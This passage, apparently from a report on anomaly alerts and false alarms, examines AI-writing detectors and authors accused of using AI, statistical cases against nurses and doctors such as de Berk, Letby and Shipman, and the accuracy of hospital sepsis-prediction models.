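| Pangram on abstracts, upper limit | 0.11% | 60 | 11 | 85% |
| Pangram on abstracts, as measured | 0.02% | 60 | 2 | 97% |

If the last row holds for manuscripts, a Pangram alert is far stronger evidence than a failed polygraph or an alert from hospital software. But none of these tests used novels. An alert is also evidence only that AI contributed to the text, and the writer's contract may allow some uses of AI and forbid others. The paper on peer reviews argues that a rule that lets reviewers use AI to polish their prose but not to generate it can't currently be enforced.

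### Screening 200 articles by one writer

Clients can screen everything a writer has ever sent them. With a detector that has a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest freelancer with 200 articles on file will have two false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, so most honest writers with a record that long would have a flag to explain. Fewer than one in 20,000 would have ten or more, so a client could reasonably treat ten flags as strong evidence against a writer.

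The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a writer's style carries over from one article to the next. Suppose one freelancer in ten writes plain prose that the detector flags 8% of the time, and the detector flags the other nine about 0.2% of the time. The overall rate is still about 1%, but over 200 articles the plain writers average 16 flags each, and more than nine in ten of them get at least ten. A client who fires anyone with ten flags would fire nearly a tenth of all honest freelancers. At the extreme, the detector might flag everything by one writer in a hundred and nothing by the rest.

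A freelancer called Michael seems to have lost his main client because of a detector, according to Authory, which sells portfolio software to writers and so has a reason to publicise such stories. The detector gave his latest articles a 95% likelihood of being AI-generated. The client then checked his earlier articles, many written before ChatGPT was widely available, and they all scored between 65% and 95%. Michael gave the client his full Google Docs edit history, but the client had already ended the contract and did not take him back, so he lost most of his income.

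The client had accidentally run a good test of the detector but drew the wrong conclusion from it. If articles from before ChatGPT score almost as high as recent ones, the detector is most likely reacting to the writer's style.

A lower error rate makes false alarms much less likely. At a rate of 0.02%, an honest writer with 200 articles would have about a 4% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. But a client can't assume that another detector is as accurate as Pangram, or that Pangram is equally accurate for every style.

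### *Wild Horse Country*

In November 2026 the literary agent Sara O'Keefe was selling a first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens. In a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted, O'Keefe said she had asked the author about AI before signing her and had a contract that banned its use for anything beyond background research. She said she had also run parts of the book through two detectors, Grammarly's and Winston's, and both had classified the text as human-written.

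Then a British publisher ran the manuscript through Pangram, which indicated AI-generated text. O'Connor Mertens said she had used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but denied using a language model for her prose. She offered eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. O'Keefe dropped her the same day, suspended every deal and promised to unwind those already agreed. She wrote that she could not represent work that was "AI generated or enhanced". O'Connor Mertens has since repeated her denial in a public statement, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

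If each draft ran to 90,000 words, reading all eleven at an ordinary pace would take about 66 hours. O'Keefe may have known some of them already, and software can compare drafts much faster, but she mentions no comparison in her letter. She treats the drafts as the author's failed argument rather than as evidence to examine.

### The Orélien affair

Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir*, about a Haitian refugee's journey to Canada, was one of the most successful French-language novels of autumn 2026. On 21 September, an anonymous account on X posted screenshots from the detector Pangram and alleged that AI had written almost all of the book. *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* (de Vignemont, 2026) reports that newspapers tried other detectors and got conflicting results. Within days, the Goncourt Academy removed the novel from contention for France's most prestigious literary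 prize.

The academy also ran the other 15 contenders through Pangram. Its president said they had passed, apart from a few trivial traces that the academy did not identify. This was fairer than checking only the accused book, but the accusation was selective. One of the people behind the account was a conservative columnist, and de Vignemont argues that they picked Orélien for political reasons. Even an accurate detector cannot correct for that, because it checks only the books that people submit.

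Orélien said he had begun the novel in 2017 and finished a draft of more than 300 pages in 2019. His Quebec publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, at first stood by him. It said it could not verify the manuscript's history from before September 2025, when it received the manuscript, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec publishing house stands by author amid AI allegations* (2026). Orélien and Boréal had begun compiling a record of how he wrote the novel, but Boréal later said he had ended that process.

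Boréal then commissioned an outside analysis of different versions of the manuscript. The Canadian Press' *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026) reports that the analysis found "AI markers" and that the metadata of some documents indicated AI use. On 21 October the publisher announced that it would not reprint the novel or publish him again, but conceded that it would probably never know how much AI had contributed. Orélien says he used AI only for research. He has admitted plagiarism in early writings, which damages his credibility but isn't evidence that a machine wrote this book.

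Metadata is better confirmation than another detector's score, because errors in metadata have different causes from a detector's errors. But if the "markers" were phrases in the drafts, they may have been much the same evidence that Pangram had already used. Either way, the analysis came weeks after the academy had acted.

### Rereading and second detectors

An editor who rereads a flagged manuscript will notice stock phrases, smooth transitions and tidy paragraphs. The detector probably flagged it for the same features, so the editor's agreement adds little evidence that AI wrote it.

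A second detector can help if it is much better than the first. In the study of web pages, Pangram cleared all 1,593 control-period pages that an older open model had flagged. But Pangram made only two errors in that sample, far too few to show whether a weaker detector would catch its mistakes.

Weaker detectors also miss a lot of AI-written text, so their "human" verdicts are unreliable. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI through GPTZero, which labelled 108 of them human. Some of the 108 may have been Pangram's mistakes, but Pangram had a low false-alarm rate in other tests, so most were probably GPTZero's misses. The two "human" results for *Wild Horse Country* are therefore weak evidence in the author's favour.

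Anyone who tries enough detectors can get the answer they want. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Detection False Economy* (2026) describes a test in which its writer ran one article, written without AI, through several detectors and got results ranging from 100% AI to human.

### What drafts and notes can prove

Better evidence has to come from outside the finished text, but each kind has limits.

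| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | The text changed over time | AI can revise a draft, or write one |
| Edit-by-edit version history | Passages grew gradually or arrived whole | A cheat can retype AI text, and honest writers paste from other files |
| Interview notes and recordings | A journalist did the reporting | AI may still have written the article |
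| A conversation about the piece | The writer can explain choices and sources | Honest writers forget, and cheats can prepare |
| Work from before ChatGPT | Whether the detector flags the writer's natural style | The writer's style or subject may have changed |

The publishing commentator Jane Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, thinks drafts and notes are nearly worthless as evidence that a writer didn't rely on AI. A novelist who is stuck can give a language model all their notes and drafts and have it repair the plot or finish the book, so someone who used AI heavily may still have an excellent paper trail. Friedman therefore advises writers not to go out of their way to create one.

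This is true of a pile of drafts, but overstated for detailed version histories. A history that shows a flagged chapter growing over three weeks, with false starts and abandoned sentences, would take considerable effort to fake. If it shows 2,000 finished words pasted in at once, the editor can ask the writer about that paste. Drafts can also count against a writer, as they did for Orélien.

Good records will not help much if the writer's account keeps changing. In July 2026, Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas, lost a two-book deal reportedly worth $2.4 million after readers of his crime novel suspected he had used AI. He said he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026). His agents withdrew the book anyway, saying they had vetted it with him earlier but could no longer substantiate what he had told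 them. Falade denies using AI, and Illingworth's *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no one asked me anything" when the rumours began. Both accounts could be true if the agents questioned him during the sale but not after the accusation.

### Asking before accusing

Publishers have good reasons to use detectors. US copyright law does not protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship, so a publisher could pay millions for a book that anyone may copy. Writers who do their own work also lose prizes and contracts to those who don't, and editors can't reliably recognize AI-written text by eye.

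Friedman suggests that an editor treat the result as a reason to ask how the writer used AI. Pangram marks individual passages, which makes that conversation more useful. The editor could ask the writer how several flagged and unflagged passages came about, without revealing which were which. A colleague who hasn't seen the scores could then judge the answers and the version history.

Asking the author is worthwhile even when the detector is very good. At a PPV of 97%, a publisher that dropped every flagged author without asking would drop about one honest writer for every 30 who had used AI. Delay also does much less harm in publishing than in a hospital, where patients could be hurt in the meantime. O'Keefe could hardly have kept selling *Wild Horse Country* without mentioning the problem, but she could have paused sales while somebody examined the drafts.

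Repeated questions wear people down. A copywriter writing for the Royal Literary Fund lost one client after an accusation in December 2022. In July 2024, a long-standing client also demanded an answer because a detector had flagged some of the copywriter's work. Clients could reduce the burden by recording alerts that a writer has already explained, so that the same habits of style do not start a new inquiry each time.

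In *We Got Hosed* (December 2026), The Martello Journal, a small literary magazine, apologised to readers for publishing work that its editors were "very confident" was AI-generated. They had received an anonymous tip and done their own analysis, but the contributor denied it. The editors declined to name the person, because they were not experts and did not want to be "judge, jury, and executioner".

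## Nurses and doctors suspected after unusual numbers of deaths

Suspicion that a nurse or doctor is killing patients often begins without software. Colleagues notice that the same person was on duty when several patients died, and somebody compares the deaths with the staff roster. This comparison is also an anomaly detector, and its alerts are particularly hard to check because the deaths may involve no crime. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society by Green, Gill and colleagues, points out that investigators have to decide whether anybody killed the patients as well as who did it. The report puts documented cases at perhaps a dozen a year among many millions of health workers worldwide, so the base rate is far lower than for drug theft or fraud.

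### Clusters that arise by chance

If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance that at least one day will have eight or more of them is above 93%, though the chance for any particular day is below 1%. Deaths on hospital wards cluster in the same way. If an innocent nurse has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing a certain run of deaths in any year, then in a country with 300,000 nurses it would happen to one of them about every three years, and her hospital would investigate her.

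The one-in-a-million figure is the chance of so many deaths if the nurse is innocent. People often mistake it for the chance that she is innocent, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Suppose the odds that a given nurse is a killer start at one to a million, and the deaths are a million times more likely with a killer on the ward than without one. The odds of guilt then rise only to even, or a 50% chance.

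Ruling out chance doesn't prove murder either. In 1988 prosecutors in Maryland tried Jane Bolding, an intensive care nurse whose patients had 47.5 times as many cardiac arrests as other nurses' patients. An epidemiologist testified that the odds of this happening by chance were about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her, saying that the state had at most placed her at the scene. (A judge had excluded her confession because the police had coerced it during a 23-hour interrogation.)

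### Why some innocent nurses see more deaths

An innocent nurse can look dangerous just because of the shifts they work. In one hospital that Green and colleagues describe, most deaths happen in the morning, when weakened organs can fail as the body wakes up. Most nurses, particularly full-time, fully qualified ones, also work in the morning, so more deaths happen while they are on duty than while they are away.

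The table gives the report's invented example of a ward with 16 suspicious deaths in 15 days.

| | Shifts | Suspicious deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse on duty, morning | 8 | 7 |
| Nurse on duty, other times | 7 | 3 |
| Nurse off duty, morning | 2 | 2 |
| Nurse off duty, other times | 28 | 4 |

On the ward, 10 patients die during the nurse's 15 shifts and 6 during the other 30. If the time of day made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only 1.7% of the time. Adjusting for the higher risk of death in the mornings raises the figure to 38%, which is no evidence against her. But if investigators wrongly add two deaths to her count and leave out two that happened when she was away, the adjusted figure falls to 3%.

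Good nurses may also have more deaths recorded on their shifts. A nurse who checks patients often will discover deaths that a less careful colleague would leave for the next shift to find. If she arrives early and stays late, more deaths will happen while she is there. Managers may give the sickest patients to the nurses they trust most.

Unusual numbers of deaths sometimes have causes unrelated to the staff. A nurse was suspected over deaths on a neonatal ward in Toronto before researchers realised that new latex products in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. On an English ward, a statistician worked out the date the death rate had risen, and a neonatologist recognised it as the day the milk formula supplier had changed.

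### How Lucia de Berk's odds became 1 in 342 million

Colleagues of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch children's nurse, had gossiped for months about her hard childhood and striking personality before a child in her care died suddenly. Hospital officials then identified eight more deaths or resuscitations on her shifts as suspicious, and investigators found others at hospitals where she had worked before. A court sentenced her to life in prison in 2003, and in 2004 an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempted murders.

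The first court consulted Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, as its statistician. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) reproduces the data he used. The last column gives the chance that a nurse who worked as many shifts as de Berk would be present at as many incidents as she was, or more, if incidents fell on shifts at random.

| Ward | All shifts | Her shifts | All incidents | Incidents on her shifts | Chance |
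|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

The calculation works like a lottery. For the children's hospital, put 1,029 tickets in a drum, 142 of them with de Berk's name on, and draw eight. In general, with N shifts of which S are hers, and I incidents in all, the chance that exactly L of them fall on her shifts is

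C(S, L) × C(N − S, I − L) / C(N, I)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Elffers multiplied the first ward's result by 27, because any of the 27 nurses there could have attracted suspicion. That made it about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the three wards' probabilities together and got 1 in 342 million.

Multiplying the probabilities was a mistake, because it penalises nurses for working in several places. A nurse with an average record at each of ten hospitals would have a probability of one half at each, and multiplying these gives 1 in 1,024. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such results, would have given about 1 in 1.6 million for de Berk. The data also recorded one shift for her on ward 41, when she had worked three. Correcting that alone would nearly triple the final probability.

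The more serious error was to assume that every nurse has the same chance of an incident on every shift. The medical specialists whom Gill and colleagues consulted thought so too, but the nurses they asked disagreed. An incident generally enters the records when a nurse decides to call a doctor, and nurses differ in how readily they call. The three authors therefore let each nurse have their own incident rate, drawn from an exponential distribution, in which low rates are common and high ones rare. If a nurse would expect m incidents on average, the chance of k or more becomes

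(m / (1 + m))ᵏ

An average nurse working de Berk's 201 shifts would expect 201 × 27/1,734, or about 3.13 incidents. De Berk had 14. The formula gives the probability of 14 or more as 0.0206, or 1 in 49.

The authors chose the exponential distribution without measuring how much nurses really differ. They call the variation "modest", but it implies that for two nurses picked at random, one will have at least double the other's rate two times in three. If the rates were spread half as widely, the probability of an innocent nurse having a record as bad as hers would be about 1 in 700. Green and colleagues say it may have been as high as 1 in 25. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case*, think that how to use statistics in such a case has no well-defined answer. But on any of these figures, a country the size of the Netherlands would have had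 several innocent nurses with such records.

### Deaths that became suspicious because she was there

All these calculations assume that the list of incidents is accurate, but the list was the weakest part of the case. Investigators had no formal definition of an incident and relied partly on the memories of witnesses who knew that de Berk was the suspect. According to *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007), investigators counted events that happened on her shifts and discarded others that happened on her colleagues' shifts.

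At the children's hospital, this left no incidents in the 887 shifts that de Berk did not work. Gill and colleagues calculated how the probability would change if people had forgotten a few incidents. One forgotten incident changes it from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 1.1 million, four change it to 1 in 30,000, and eight change it to 1 in 1,889. Eight forgotten incidents would mean errors in fewer than 1% of the shifts.

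A medical review of each death might have corrected the list, but the reviewers knew about the roster. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) reports that several medical experts gave de Berk's presence as their reason for classifying certain incidents as inexplicable, and hence suspicious. The court then had statistical and medical evidence that looked separate, although the medical opinions partly repeated the roster comparison.

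The appeal court said it had not based its verdict on statistical calculations. But it held that once one or two murders had been convincingly proved, it could treat the rest as proved because so many incidents on one nurse's shifts were "very improbable". The judges were therefore still relying on a probability, but they gave no number that a statistician could dispute.

The judges in de Berk's trial asked her why so many of her patients had died, and she couldn't tell them. Independent experts later found explanations. Her managers had rated her an excellent nurse and given her harder tasks, and at about the same time the hospital had begun moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her medium-care ward. The philosopher Ton Derksen and his sister Metta de Noo, a doctor, reviewed the medical records and found inconsistencies in how investigators had classified and timed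 several incidents. De Berk left prison in 2008, more than six years after her arrest, and a court acquitted her in 2010.

### Reviewers who do not know who was on duty

The RSS report recommends that experts remain "blind" to anything they do not need to answer their question. A lead investigator knows the whole case and decides what needs examining. A toxicologist receives blood samples without learning which patients the suspect could have reached. A pathologist records whether each death looks suspicious before learning who was on duty.

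To show why this matters, the report cites an experiment in which Itiel Dror and colleagues asked forensic pathologists to judge a child's death from the same autopsy findings. The pathologists were more likely to call it homicide if they read that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and with a grandmother. Some commentators defended the pathologists, arguing that such facts are relevant to how a child died. American forensic pathologists have also objected to blinding in general, saying that only a pathologist can tell which parts of the background matter medically.

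Green and colleagues answer that the court will consider the background anyway. If the pathologist uses the suspect's presence to call a death suspicious, and the court then counts her presence at a suspicious death against her, the same fact is counted twice. Asking the pathologist for a written opinion before revealing the background would address much of the objection, because everyone could see what changed afterwards.

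Blinding has practical limits. Nurses sign the notes, so someone has to remove the names. The hospital must also send the reviewers the records of every death in the period, including those that happened when the suspect was absent. If it sends only the deaths on one nurse's shifts, she will have been present at every death the reviewers find suspicious, even if they don't know who she is.

The report also recommends that a panel of experts, independent of both the suspect and the hospital, guide the investigation. Police usually depend on the hospital to explain what might have caused the deaths, and its managers may find it easier to believe that one nurse is to blame than to admit that they cut staffing. Other recommendations are to consult qualified statisticians, to measure the effect of other possible causes before blaming anyone, and to state both how large an effect is and how unlikely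 it would be by chance.

### Lucy Letby

Lucy Letby was a nurse on the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in England. In August 2023 a jury convicted her of murdering seven babies and of seven counts of attempted murder, and in July 2024 a second jury convicted her of another attempted murder. She is serving whole-life sentences and maintains that she is innocent. In 2024 the Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal against either jury's verdicts.

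Senior doctors at the hospital first connected Letby with the deaths when they noticed how often she had been present. At the first trial, prosecutors showed the jury a chart of which nurses were on duty at each suspicious event, and Letby was the only one marked for all of them. But the prosecutors offered no probability like the one in de Berk's trial, and the chart was a small part of their case. Medical experts testified that someone had injected babies with air, overfed them with milk or poisoned them with insulin. Blood tests on two babies showed a lot of insulin but little C-peptide, which the body releases along with its own insulin. Jurors also heard from Letby's colleagues and saw notes she had written, one of which contained both an apparent confession and claims of innocence.

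Critics say that the chart left out events that did not fit. The statistician John O'Quigley, quoted by The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, said it showed only that when Letby was on duty, "she was on duty". According to the same article, Phil Hammond, a doctor who writes for Private Eye, counted at least 35 other deaths or collapses that the chart should have included, and 10 deaths when Letby was not on duty. If Hammond's count is right, nobody can use the chart to compare death rates with and without her. But the count would not show that the seven deaths were natural, because babies can also die of natural causes on a unit where someone is committing murder.

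The medical evidence matters much more. In February 2025 a panel of 14 specialists, assembled by the neonatologist Shoo Lee to work with Lucy Letby's defence, announced that it had found no medical evidence of murder. It attributed the deaths and collapses to natural causes or poor care. Defenders of the convictions reply that juries heard months of evidence, that appeal judges rejected some of the main medical objections, and that nobody has yet cross-examined the panel. The prosecution's lead medical expert, Dewi Evans, has said that he identified suspicious events before he knew of any suspect. If so, the objection about circular reasoning does not apply to his first list, though critics dispute how investigators arrived at the final one.

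A public inquiry reported in September 2026 that some babies would have lived if managers had acted sooner, according to *Questions swirl over child killer Lucy Letby’s case* (Stockwell, 2026). The inquiry was set up to examine the hospital's response, not to retry the case. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) had hoped it would also consider how courts use statistics, but it did not plan to, according to a correction to the *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case*. The inquiry instead examined whether people should have raised concerns about the hospital's data earlier.

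As of early December 2026, the convictions stand. Letby's lawyers applied in 2025 to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the Court of Appeal. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that they asked for an urgent review in November 2026, citing alleged disclosure failures and reported clinical safety concerns involving a prosecution expert. One News Page's *Police probe part of Lucy Letby investigation* (2026) reports that London's Metropolitan Police have been asked to look at one "specific aspect" of the original investigation.

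### Harold Shipman and the cost of missing a murderer

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in the north of England, killed patients with diamorphine injections for more than 20 years. Most were older women. In 2000, a jury convicted him of 15 murders. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a public inquiry had identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims by 2004.

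Other doctors noticed how many of Shipman's patients were dying, and in March 1998 the police investigated. According to the Shipman Inquiry, a detective collected death certificates and a doctor at the health authority examined patients' medical records. The police found too little evidence to charge him. Investigators later discovered that Shipman had falsified records to make healthy patients appear to have been ill, so the review had tested the suspicion against evidence he had written himself. The police made progress only after learning that somebody had altered patients' wills in his favour.

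The death counts alone gave an accurate estimate of the number of victims. A 2001 review by Richard Baker compared the death certificates Shipman had signed with those signed by other local doctors, and estimated 224 excess deaths among patients aged 65 or over. A year later, the inquiry confirmed almost exactly that many victims in the same age group.

### A running score for deaths

After the trial, statisticians asked how early such a count could have exposed him. They used methods that weapons factories had applied in the Second World War to notice when a production line was going wrong. They could not simply test his figures every month, since anyone tested often enough will eventually look unusual.

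The sequential probability ratio test asks, after each new result, how much more likely the results so far would be if the death rate were raised than if it were normal. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, turns this into a running score. The article *Debate*, on monitoring surgeons, gives a version that changes the score after each patient:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + m)

m = log[R / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient dies

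m = log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient survives

Here p is the patient's expected risk of death, and R is the factor of increase in the odds of death that the chart should detect. If p is 2% and R is 2, each death adds 0.67 to the score and each survival subtracts 0.02. The score can't go below zero, so a surgeon's ten good years can't offset a later decline.

The chart raises an alarm when the score crosses a limit. With a limit of 3, a surgeon whose patients faced double the normal odds of death would trigger an alarm after roughly 300 patients on average. A surgeon with normal results would also trigger a false alarm about once every few thousand patients.

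*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied this kind of test to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over. The test could in theory have detected him at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. He had killed more than 60 people by then, and he went on to kill at least 150 more. In practice nobody could have run the test, because no one collected death rates for individual doctors.

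### Twelve alarms and one murderer

The inquiry then asked a team at Imperial College London whether charts could monitor all family doctors. In *Following Shipman* (2003), Paul Aylin and colleagues on the team report a trial on 1,009 doctors, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages, so the team widened the normal range to allow for differences between patients that it could not measure. Shipman was among the 33 doctors who crossed the alarm limit at the more sensitive of two settings and the 12 who crossed it at the stricter one.

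About 27,000 family doctors worked in England and Wales. If they resembled those in the trial, even the stricter setting would have flagged nearly 300 innocent doctors.

The team calculated that the more sensitive setting had a false-alarm rate of 5%, where an alarm is false if the doctor's death rate is not really raised. This is consistent with 32 of the 33 flagged doctors being innocent, because most of their death rates probably were raised, but for reasons other than murder.

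*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined five of the 11 innocent doctors flagged at the stricter setting. Their patients had died at 1.45 to 2.39 times the rate expected for their age and sex. More than a third of the deaths were in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally, and the doctors with the largest shares of nursing-home deaths had the highest death rates. Billett, Kendall and Old concluded that the rates were high because these doctors had many nursing-home residents on their lists. Other investigators of flagged doctors reached the same conclusion.

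Two experienced family doctors also read the notes of 153 patients who had died. In 39 cases, neither doctor was confident that they would have signed the death certificate. The patient's history seldom fitted the certified cause of death in these cases, which made them look suspicious at first, but only one of the 39 files had adequate information about the final illness, compared with 81% of the rest. Some of the missing details were probably in the nursing homes' own records.

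Billett and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers knew which doctors were under investigation and did not read any other doctors' files for comparison. They also warn against dismissing a high death rate just because the patients lived in nursing homes, since the care there can be poor.

### Check the data before the person

Spiegelhalter and Best expected many signals to come from bad data or an unusual mix of patients, and recommended a "cautious multistage procedure" for following them up. A hospital can first check that the list of deaths is complete and that the times and shifts are correct. It can then ask whether the patients were sicker than usual, and whether staffing, supplies or admission rules had changed. It should investigate an individual only if these checks don't explain the excess deaths.

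This order puts the most common explanations first, and it does almost no harm to an innocent nurse because nobody has to name her. It also protects the evidence. Once a ward knows which nurse the managers suspect, witnesses remember her shifts better than other people's, and no later review can fully undo that.

If a suspect is guilty, as Shipman was, patients may die while analysts correct the data. The decision rule used earlier for suspensions can show when to act sooner. Suppose that moving an innocent nurse to office work for a month does £20,000 of harm, and that leaving a murderer on the ward leads to two deaths, with each life valued at £2 million. The move is then justified if the chance of guilt exceeds about 0.5%. If the odds of guilt start at one in a million and the cluster of deaths multiplies them by 1,000, the chance is still only 0.1%, too low to justify the move. A blinded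 toxicology result that multiplied the odds by another 100 would raise the chance to about 9%, which is high enough to justify the move but far too low to convict.

These figures are invented. If the starting odds were ten times higher, the cluster of deaths alone would justify moving the nurse. A hospital that can't tell whether the odds are high enough could have a second nurse present whenever she gives medicines, which would harm her much less than moving her. If someone has seen her harm a patient, the hospital should remove her at once and check the data afterwards.

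Monitoring cannot replace such reports from colleagues. In a pilot scheme in Northern Ireland, 22.5% of medical practices merged or split within five years and so dropped out of the monitoring. A murderer could also escape the monitoring by moving to another practice.

English hospitals now receive alerts that flag a type of care rather than a member of staff. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Imperial College has run CUSUM charts on 122 diagnoses and procedures since 2007 and writes to a hospital trust when its death rate for one of them is high. Soon after the system began, its alerts helped trigger the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

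## Sepsis alerts and the nurses who must answer them

Hospitals also use software to monitor patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the body's organs. The alert names a patient, and often a nurse has to answer it. A nurse who acts on a false alert exposes the patient to treatment that can do harm, but if she overrules a correct one, the patient may die and she may face discipline.

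### When does sepsis begin?

Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and often intravenous fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But early sepsis is easy to miss because its signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, have many other causes.

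It is hard to say when a patient's sepsis began, even in retrospect. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits to Massachusetts hospitals.

| Definition | Main use | Events that fix the time of onset | Cases | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 4.1 hours |
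| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 1.7 hours |

An alert three hours after arrival could therefore be an early warning under one definition and too late under another. Two of the definitions also depend on what clinicians did, which makes them proxy labels. If nobody orders a culture or antibiotics for a patient with sepsis, the records show no sepsis, and a correct alert about that patient counts as a false alarm.

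### How the alerts work

The most widely used sepsis models come from Epic, a company that makes electronic patient records. Epic's software scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using data such as age, laboratory results, vital signs and medicines. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

Hospitals also choose who receives the alerts. The hospital chain HCA sends them to clinical teams' mobile devices, according to Becker's Hospital Review. At Duke University's hospital, nurses monitored the alerts on iPads and had to phone an emergency doctor about each high-risk patient. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that nurses had problems when they followed this protocol.

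### The first Epic model

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an outside test of Epic's first model, which hundreds of US hospitals were already using. They examined 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the stays it flagged, 12% involved sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

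Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that clinicians would have had to examine 15 patients to find one with sepsis, even if each patient triggered only one alert. (A positive predictive value of 12% implies about eight patients.) To find one whose sepsis would begin within four hours, they would have had to examine 109.

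Many of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and cited a smaller study that linked the model to lower mortality. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic had trained the model on billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. A later Michigan study supports this criticism. When researchers used only data recorded before a patient's tests or treatment began, the model did no better than chance (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

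### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It learns from Sepsis-3 cases instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside test and covered 227,091 visits at four US health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value (PPV) ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model. The new version did nearly as well on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, so it has largely fixed the original's worst fault. The journalist Anuja Vaidya reports that an Epic spokesperson now cites the study as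 independent validation, but Wong and colleagues warn of a low PPV and a high alert burden.

Most published positive predictive values (PPVs) count each patient once, but nurses can receive repeated alerts about the same patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new model at three Boston-area hospitals without retraining it. Its PPV was 14.5% per patient but about 4% per prediction, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

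### A system with better results

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts a doctor or another senior clinician to record whether a flagged patient has sepsis. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers two years of its use at five hospitals. Suchi Saria, one of the lead researchers, founded the company that sells the system.

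The table compares the published results. The shares flagged for Wong and colleagues and for Tuttle and colleagues, and the PPV for TREWS, are calculated from the published figures.

| Test | Sepsis cases flagged | All patients flagged | PPV per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first model, Michigan | 33% | 18% | 12% |
| Epic's second, Wong and colleagues | 60% | 5–19% | 13–26% |
| Epic's second, Tuttle and colleagues | 62% | 14% | 14.5% |
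| Epic's second, Dutta and colleagues | 82% | 21% | 11% |
| TREWS, Henry and colleagues | 82% | 7% | 25% |

The hospitals and definitions differ, but TREWS appears to catch as many cases as Epic's model does at its most sensitive setting, while sending about a third as many alerts.

It may also save lives. In a 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues, patients with sepsis were 18.7% less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if nobody did. But the study did not assign patients at random, and an overwhelmed team might both answer alerts late and lose more patients, as Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss correct alerts about severely ill patients, who are more likely to die anyway. Adams's team adjusted for many such differences, but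 only for those they had measured.

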